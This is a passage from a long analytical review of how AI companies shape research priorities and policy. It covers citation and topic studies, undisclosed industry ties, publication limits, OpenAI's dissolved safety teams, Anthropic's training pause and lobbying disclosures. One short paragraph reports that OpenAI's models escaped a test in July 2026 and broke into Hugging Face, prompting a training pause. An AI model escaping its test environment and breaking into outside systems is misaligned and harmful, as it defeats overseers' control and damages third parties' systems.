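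Giziński and colleagues ran a "memetic" study, tracing ideas as they spread through the literature to see which kind of institution they came from. As Gnewuch and colleagues summarize it, papers from large technology companies drew a disproportionate number of citations, but the most influential work came from companies and universities working together. This fits well with Ahmed and Wahed's version of the compute divide, in which a few elite universities keep up with the companies they partner with, and poorly with a simpler version in which companies leave academics behind.

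None of these studies can show why people cite company papers. Meta's researchers introduced PyTorch, a software library that much of the field uses, and authors who build a model with it cite the PyTorch paper whatever the model is for. These citations don't show that Meta changed what the authors study, although free tools can make some methods easier to use than others.

### Topics and methods

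Studies of papers' topics give more direct evidence of the direction of research. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used a statistical model to sort AI papers from a large online preprint repository into topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across them. Topic diversity had stopped growing in the years before the study, and papers with a company author covered a narrower range than the rest. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, a family of methods that use a lot of computing power to learn patterns from very large datasets. They did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical implications of AI, and on applications such as health.

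Companies have a reason to prefer methods that use data and computers they already own. Klinger and colleagues add a reason for anyone to neglect unfashionable methods. Keeping such a method alive benefits the whole field if the popular one later disappoints, but the researcher who does so gets little of that benefit. Deep learning itself attracted few researchers for decades, until hardware that companies had built for video games turned out to suit it. Klinger and colleagues also note that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the game of Go in 2016, combined deep learning with an older search method. That combination was possible only because some researchers had kept working on search.

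However, fields also converge on methods because they work. Without company money, researchers might still have moved into deep learning, only more slowly, and the topic counts can't rule that out. The counts show that the whole field was shifting toward deep learning and that companies had shifted further.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how far company papers address ethics. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found that company papers discuss the social side of technology as well as technical matters. Both findings can be true, since a technical paper may spend a page on its social effects without being a study of them. Hagendorff and Meding expect companies to influence research mainly through the choice of topics.

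Strauss and colleagues examined how much research concerns AI systems that people already use. With the help of an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439, then searched the titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects. Only 4% of company papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, invented facts, coding errors or copyright. Company safety research had moved toward testing and adjusting models before release, and attention to bias had declined until only academics still worked on it.

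Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the gap, since evidence of harm can hurt the company that publishes it. If fear of bad publicity were the explanation, university researchers with no product to protect should have filled the gap, but the universities' share was 6%, hardly better than the companies'. By the study's raw counts, 18% of company papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 13% of university papers.

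One reason they haven't is that records of what users ask a chatbot and how it answers belong to the company that runs it, and outsiders see little of them. A company can therefore influence academic research simply by not sharing its records. Another possible reason is that the universities are not a clean comparison group. Stanford, MIT and Berkeley appear both in this sample and in the one where Abdalla and Abdalla found many professors with company ties. Academic fashion probably matters too. Birhane and colleagues found that the most-cited machine learning papers emphasize performance and technical novelty, and a careful study of how a hospital uses an existing chatbot offers little of either.

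The finding also fits poorly with the theory of external harm, which predicts that companies will study failures that hurt their customers and neglect those that hurt outsiders. Invented facts and coding errors hurt paying customers directly, yet they are on the list of neglected subjects. The most likely explanation is that companies do study these errors but keep the fixes as trade secrets. A survey of published work would then understate how much companies know, and the public would still not have the results.

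### The same researcher in two jobs

The ideal way to separate a company's effect on research from its choice of people would be to assign researchers to companies and universities at random and compare what they publish. In *I, Google*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Yue (2023) found a partial substitute in the 3,965 AI researchers in the publication record who held a university post and a company post at the same time.

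Yue compared each researcher's papers only with others the same person published that year, some with teams that had many company authors and some with university teams. This controls for the researcher's talent and general interests that year, which are the same for both sets of papers. Yue also adjusted for the university involved and the co-authors' experience. One of the researchers, Joelle Pineau, worked for both McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she published a paper with industry colleagues on how to do reliable research in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. With university co-authors, she published on cancer treatment in mice and on controlling a smart wheelchair.

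Selection explained most of the companies' lead in citations. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in five years, about 200% more than the average of 38 for other papers. Among the researchers with two posts, the gap shrank to 71%. After all the adjustments, a fully corporate paper had 12% to 44% more citations, relative to the norms of its field, than a purely academic one by the same person. The low estimate gives less weight to a few extremely popular papers, while the high one counts them in full. Only 5% of the papers were fully corporate, and the estimates imply a smaller gain for a typical mixed paper.

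Yue explains the gain with a simple model of how researchers choose projects. Suppose a researcher has two ideas. The first has a scientific value of 10 and a commercial value of 4, while the second has a scientific value of 7 and a commercial value of 9. At a university she picks the first and produces a paper worth 10. At a company she picks the second, but the company's computers, data and engineers raise the paper's scientific value by 50%, to 10.5. Measured by citations, science gains slightly, but the first idea goes undone.

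The model predicts the largest gain among the most successful papers, where scientific and commercial value happen to coincide, and the gain was in fact largest there. Full company involvement raised a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% by about 64%, from a low base. The gain was also larger at companies that published more research. It came from more than 20 firms, not just Google, but did not appear at older industrial firms such as Siemens and Motorola.

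Corporate papers also differed in subject. They were about 53% less likely to be in medicine, 74% less likely to be in biochemistry and 10% less likely to be in physics, and more likely to be in core computer science or engineering. Most of these researchers' company posts were at information technology, telecommunications or chip firms, so Yue interprets the difference as a shift toward the employers' commercial interests. Aghion and colleagues' theory of why companies pay scientists to give up their freedom predicts this shift.

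The evidence that researchers change subject when they take company posts is weaker than it looks. A professor who also works at Google may take a medical idea to her university team because the hospital is across the street, and a language idea to Google because Google has the text. Her Google papers will then contain less medicine than her university papers, even if she does as much medical research as she would have done without the company. The comparison shows where researchers do each kind of project. Showing that they dropped medicine would require following people before and after they took a company post and comparing them with similar people who never did. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest such a before-and-after study as future work.

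Yue recognizes the sorting problem and calls the main citation estimate a "conditional correlation" instead of a treatment effect. On citations, he reasonably argues that researchers would take their best ideas to a company mainly because its resources make good ideas better, which is the benefit he is trying to measure. The citation gain also shrank only slightly, to about 11%, when he limited the analysis to teams that had worked together before and so had less reason to form around a single promising idea. Neither argument addresses whether sorting explains the papers' subjects.

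The study covers only AI researchers, and its citation data covers only papers published before 2018. Yue also made a rough comparison across other sciences, without any of the controls. Papers with company authors had more citations in medicine, biochemistry and pharmaceuticals, and fewer in physics, chemistry and earth science. Selection explained most of the gap in AI, so it may also explain much of these raw differences.

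### Ties that readers cannot see

Readers can allow for a company's interest in a paper only if they know about it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tested how often readers can do so. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, then searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, worked for or published jointly with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within the three to five years covered by the journal's own disclosure policy.

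By this standard, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the academic editors who handled such papers also had ties, and the published papers disclosed none of the editors' ties.

The definition is broad enough that a new paper about X counts as tied if one of its authors wrote a paper with a Google employee three years ago. But the search missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also listed their own ties in unusual detail, including conference lodging that Google and Meta had paid for.

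Papers with company ties were overrepresented in research on why people share false headlines, and scarce in research on how platforms shape what spreads. This is what one would expect if companies preferred to direct attention toward users and away from their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the ties changed scientists' interests or whether companies chose scientists whose interests already suited them. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, which makes selection plausible and also means that a few choices by companies could matter a lot.

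The 49% figure and the low rate of disclosure may not hold for AI. The sample comes from famous general-science journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the study's own researchers doubt that the result extends to less prominent venues. Social media scholars also often study harm from a specific company's product, using data that only the company can supply. Much AI research doesn't need a company's permission, although studies of deployed chatbots increasingly resemble social media research. Yue also observes that AI researchers tend to see a company affiliation as prestigious, so they have less reason to hide a current job.

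The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked, so authors could leave out past grants and consulting without breaking any rule. Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a conflict-of-interest checkbox at submission. NeurIPS has required authors to disclose funding and financial conflicts since 2020, and Hagendorff and Meding found that only a handful of papers had volunteered such statements before then. Mandatory disclosure still depends on what authors consider a conflict. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman and others describe papers whose authors reported company funding but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues guess that many researchers sincerely consider such money irrelevant to their choices.

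Evidence from medicine is a reason to doubt that belief. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely than studies with no industry funding to reach a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion. None of the AI studies above made the equivalent comparison. It would be harder in AI because many papers present a new method and have no product to judge. Papers that test a company's model for bias or danger would be easier to compare, since their conclusions can be clearly favorable or unfavorable to the company.

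### What company research adds

Company ties have also benefited research. Companies have larger datasets, more computers and more engineers than universities, and for years many of them let researchers publish work that used these resources. Yue gives the example of "distillation", a technique for making a small model perform almost as well as a large one. Researchers at Cornell had an early version of the idea. Nearly a decade later, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks, the systems behind deep learning, and used Google's speech and image data to show that it worked at scale. Google had a commercial interest in the technique because smaller models could run on phones. The conference they submitted the paper to rejected it, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations.

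Teams that combine company and academic researchers seem to do especially well. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research that found joint papers more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge. Some of this advantage surely reflects selection, as in Yue's data, because companies seek out strong academics. But selection is unlikely to explain all of it, since a citation gain remained after Yue's controls.

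A university that refused all company money would probably lose some good research, and a field that relied entirely on that money would probably lose some research in medicine and physics. Both losses are hard to see in publication records, which contain only papers that researchers wrote and, at companies, that managers let them publish. When Yue was writing, Google and Facebook published much of their research, while Apple and Amazon typically did not let their researchers publish.

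Yue concludes that if a government gives computing power to AI researchers in general, part of it will go to work that companies would have supported anyway. He would direct it to projects that apply AI to medicine, the earth sciences and the physical sciences, where companies have less interest. That would do little for the study of deployed systems, because even a professor with a large grant can't see a chatbot's records. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to usage data, probably with legal protection for the companies, which could otherwise be sued over what the data reveal.

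## What insiders and company decisions show about research priorities

Evidence about unpublished research has to come from people who worked at the companies and from the companies' announced decisions. An employer steers research by choosing whom to hire, who gets computing time, which papers are published and which teams continue. It can also ask staff to sign contracts that limit what they say about these choices. Every large employer has these powers and often uses them for routine reasons, such as saving money. A case shows commercial influence only if there is some evidence of what the researchers would otherwise have done.

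### Contracts that limit speech

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also barred former staff from disparaging it, and promised not to enforce this against people who raised safety concerns.

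Silence before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that staff were content. The people who did speak aren't a representative sample either, since some had a grievance or had joined a competitor.

### Review before publication

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020, she and co-authors inside and outside the company wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, the biases they absorb from their training text and people's tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she and her co-authors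 had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 and became widely known, so Google did not keep its argument from readers. The larger effect may have been on researchers who stayed at Google. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. Those requests are better evidence of influence than Gebru's departure, because the drafts show what the authors would otherwise have published.

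Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 from its two main AI labs, later tightened its review of research papers, largely to keep ideas from rivals. In April 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. Staff also said the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear that it would look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and the company said its teams could still publish. An embargo delays publication more than it changes what researchers study, but for six months nobody outside the company can check the work or build on it.

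Limits on publishing can also lead staff to leave. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the limits had become too much for him, although he thought companies could reasonably restrict what staff publish and had helped write OpenAI's rules. In December 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had also left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. People familiar with the team said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world.

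Kwon's argument is a reason to do more than research, but it doesn't justify holding back an unwelcome result. The accusation, however, rests on a few people's descriptions of work that outsiders haven't seen. Dated drafts, like those in the Google cases, would be much stronger evidence.

### Compute and hiring

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years. The pledge did not cover compute secured later, so it amounted to less than a fifth of the company's future computing power. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or five a year if divided evenly. If the whole company used 250 units in the third year, the team's share that year would be 2%.

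Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received the share of compute it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had an interest in how the two companies compared, but Kahn's sources supported his account. Outsiders can't calculate the shortfall without OpenAI's own figures.

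Research other than safety also ran short of resources. OpenAI's video and image generation teams worked with limited resources, according to Dataconomy's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The company wound down several projects unrelated to language after Altman issued a "code red" memo in December 2025 about improving its main product. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remained committed to long-term research and that releasing products gives scientists faster feedback. If the report is right, OpenAI directed compute to the product that customers were already judging, at the expense of other commercial research as well as safety. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones better than it fits a particular dislike of safety work.

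Evidence about hiring is weaker. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI remained by August 2024. The company had also hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer, but any company growing as fast as OpenAI needs such executives, and Kokotajlo's figure doesn't count replacements for the safety staff who left.

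Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition for staff can also push companies toward safety. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

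### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI closed, merged or rearranged five safety-related groups between 2024 and 2026. It disputes the most recent case.

| Group | Its work | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after both leaders resigned | To integrate the work across its research |
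| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024, as Brundage left | It supported Brundage's choice to work outside industry |
| Mission alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Disbanded in early 2026, with seven staff reassigned | A routine reorganization |
| Safety systems | Testing and safeguards for models | Placed under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026 | Faster training and shorter release cycles |
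| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Work divided by subject in July 2026 | It denies having disbanded the team |

The newsletter Platformer, whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, made the third closure public in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, compared it to the end of the superalignment team two years earlier. But superalignment did technical research, while the mission alignment team had the looser task of promoting OpenAI's purpose, so its closure is weaker evidence about research priorities.

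The best source on the July 2026 merger is Chen's memo to staff, which WIRED obtained. Chen wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left the same month as the merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics and the former head of mission alignment had also left by mid-August.

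In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the newspaper and OpenAI agreed on most of the facts. Senior staff in separate groups now handled separate risks, but the newspaper and OpenAI disagreed over whether this arrangement still amounted to a team.

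OpenAI has a reasonable argument for mergers of this kind. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can catch problems earlier than an outside group that sees only the finished product. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the argument holds if the same work makes a model both safer and more useful, but not if safety and usefulness compete for staff time. Chen's memo also suggests that OpenAI was organizing safety work around its release schedule. The closures alone don't show whether the amount of safety research fell. Outsiders would need staff numbers, compute and results from before and after each change.

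### Decisions to slow down

Companies have also moved people and computing time toward safety. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was poor.

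He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on better models. The staff moves may affect the direction of research most, because they change what more than 100 people work on.

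The training delay itself probably does little to slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The 14-day wait would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of the research. The group's median estimate is that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

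Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's own model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither calculation covers the benefit Amodei gave as his reason. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

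Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic announced it 11 days after listing on the stock market. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A costly decision would normally lower a share price, but a newly listed company's price moves for many reasons, so one day's rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Amodei's theory also implies that caution can help a company commercially by attracting staff and customers. If it does, the delay is an example of commercial incentives rewarding safety, as the optimists in the theoretical debate expect, rather than of a company overriding those incentives.

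It is hard to check how much Anthropic sacrificed by pausing pretraining. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That depends on employees being free to speak, which is hard to assume after the exit agreements of 2024. The training schedule from before the decision and records of how Anthropic used the spare compute would be better evidence.

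Critics had raised this problem before. When Anthropic slowed some of its work earlier in 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the leading company set the pace. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted the sincerity of Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow development worldwide. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

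OpenAI has also paused training. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. Because the cause was public, the pause is easier to believe than an unprompted one. But it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities, since almost any company would stop after such a breach.

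Announced delays are also a selected sample of a company's decisions. Suppose a company chooses between speed and caution twenty times in a year, picks speed eighteen times, and announces only the two decisions to be cautious. Someone who reads only the announcements will think it always chooses caution, while someone who hears only from staff who resigned over the other eighteen will think it never does. An outside review can correct for this if the reviewers see ordinary decisions as well as notable ones. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Readers of Amodei's essay need that figure to judge how much a six-week delay matters.

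### How OpenAI writes about ethics and safety

A company's website is an even more selective source, but it shows how the company wants others to see its priorities. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its site between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained the word "ethics" or a variant, and the one that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber had included it. In 2024, the site used forms of "safe" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of those used the word "ethics" in the text.

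Of 180 research papers that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, 31 (17%) used some form of the word "ethics", and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment. They argue that this favors technical staff over social scientists and people affected by AI, and that it amounts to "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to improve a reputation without accepting any real constraint.

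The word counts don't support all of that. "Ethics" never appeared more than twice a year on the website before 2024, so OpenAI did not abandon a term it had once used often. The totals also don't adjust for how much OpenAI posted each year. Counts of single words can mislead as well. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which a trained system chooses its next action, and an article about protecting children can deal with ethics without using the word. The counts do show that OpenAI presents these subjects mainly as matters of safety and risk. Showing that its research followed the same pattern would require comparing the words with budgets and projects, and Wilfley and colleagues recommend that researchers study how such statements match practice.

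### What university researchers say

Companies can't close a university team or stop a professor's paper unless a contract gives them that right. In *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) interviewed 90 academics in university-based AI research networks about how they deal with industry. Much of the encouragement to work with companies came from national research funders and university leaders, who rewarded academics for attracting company investment. The academics used companies' interest to pursue their own projects, but sometimes put the companies' goals ahead of their own.

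Berman and colleagues also found that academics had adopted some of the companies' commercial thinking. They favored general results that could scale and apply across many uses and places. A researcher with that preference might, for instance, develop a method for reading medical scans anywhere rather than work on the problems of one rural hospital. Scientists valued general results long before AI companies existed, so industry may be only partly responsible for this preference. The interviews can't measure how large industry's part is, and academics outside such networks may have less contact with companies. But the interviews do identify a kind of influence that doesn't require a company to reject a paper or dissolve a team. If a government rewards universities for finding industry partners, academics may choose topics that suit companies before any company asks them to.

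## What lobbying filings and election spending show

Companies' attempts to influence the law are better documented than their influence on research, because US law requires lobbyists and super PACs to report what they spend. The reports show who paid and roughly how much, but they give much less information about what a company asked for or whether it got it.

### What a federal lobbying report contains

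An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying the federal government, and must then file a report every quarter. Each report must list the general subjects, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each subject. It must also give a single good-faith estimate of the organization's total lobbying costs, rounded to the nearest $10,000. These rules are in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House.

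A company that reports its lobbying of Congress doesn't have to divide its total spending among the issues it lists or state which side it took. A company that lists a bill may have wanted to pass it, block it or change one clause. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for some disasters, while Anthropic supported a different bill that would make developers publish safety plans. If the two companies had the same disagreement over bills in Congress, their lobbying reports could look identical.

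A company's choice of accounting method determines whether its federal lobbying report includes state lobbying. Under the standard method, the company counts only federal lobbying and the preparation for it, and it can leave out the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. If it uses the definitions in tax law instead, its total must include state and local lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public. Two companies that report the same amount may therefore have paid for quite different activities.

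A company's reported lobbying total includes the part of its trade group dues that pays for lobbying, but doesn't list it separately. The company must ask each association it belongs to how much that part is. Suppose a company spends $1 million on its own lobbying staff, $400,000 on outside lobbying firms and $100,000 on dues that a trade group uses for lobbying. It reports $1.5 million. The outside firms also report their $400,000, and the trade group's total includes the $100,000, so anyone who adds up all the reports gets $2 million.

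Research counts as lobbying only if somebody prepares it for use in contacts with officials, so a grant for a think tank's general work on AI would normally not appear in lobbying filings. Nor would advice from a lobbying firm that hasn't registered to lobby for the client. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defense company that works on its AI message with Forbes Tate. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the public can't see the fees.

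Companies in the European Union's Transparency Register estimate their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range, and name the EU laws they want to influence and the associations they belong to. As in the United States, they don't have to give a cost for each issue. The register also covers publicity campaigns and commissioned policy papers. The European Commission separately publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, while American reports name only the agency or chamber of Congress that was lobbied.

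### How much the companies spend

The amounts in the table come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The subjects come from several quarters of filings, as summarized by Axios in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and an earlier report (2025).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Some of the subjects it has reported |
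|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | Satellites, music licensing, taxes, telehealth, AI |
| Google | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI training for workers |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Taxes, digital trade, software patents, AI in education |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, AI safety standards, defense purchasing, AI in health care |
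| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Amazon's $4.36 million includes an unknown amount spent lobbying on satellites and music licensing, so it doesn't measure AI lobbying alone. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to a measure of AI lobbying because AI is their whole business. Totals also vary with how the spending is counted. For the same quarter, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, and about $3 million for Microsoft. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, so its total depends on which ones are included, and something similar may explain the difference for Microsoft.

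Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, still the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. The watchdog may have added reports from the companies' outside lobbying firms, which would count some of the money twice. The growth rate is probably safer to use than the dollar figure.

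Researchers estimate spending on AI alone by searching the filings for keywords. Bloomberg Government added up the fees on filings that mentioned AI or a related term, such as robotics, self-driving cars or smart glasses, and found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This total overstates AI spending by counting the whole fee even if AI was one issue among ten, but it omits what companies spend on their own lobbying staff. Some of the money also came from outside the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, about as much as Nvidia did.

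Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing fees. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists (26%) mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most of these lobbyists, with 91. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. The count relies on a keyword search, so it misses filings that describe lobbying about a data center only as "energy infrastructure", and it counts a lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else.

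Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but their counts can't show that. Some of the 3,570 lobbyists wanted stricter rules, and Congress may have been too divided to pass a law even without the lobbying.

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI used 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Issue One analysis that Munis reported, and 324 in the second. That is more than one for every two members of Congress. Yet the companies spend little on lobbying for their size. At the rate it earned money in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in enough to cover its second-quarter lobbying in about fifteen minutes. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying works mainly as free staff work for friendly legislators. If so, a few well-informed lobbyists can achieve a lot even if their employers spend little.

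Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is in conflict with the government. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026, when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline for a time, and the company's lobbying spending rose again that quarter. Comparing spending with results would therefore misleadingly suggest that lobbying made the government treat Anthropic worse.

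### Former officials and executives in government

Companies also hire former government employees, a practice that critics call the revolving door. The federal guidance gives the example of a former congressional chief of staff who becomes a lobbyist. After a one-year ban on lobbying her old office ends, she phones the legislator she used to work for and asks about the status of a bill. The question would normally be routine, but her client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the legislator.

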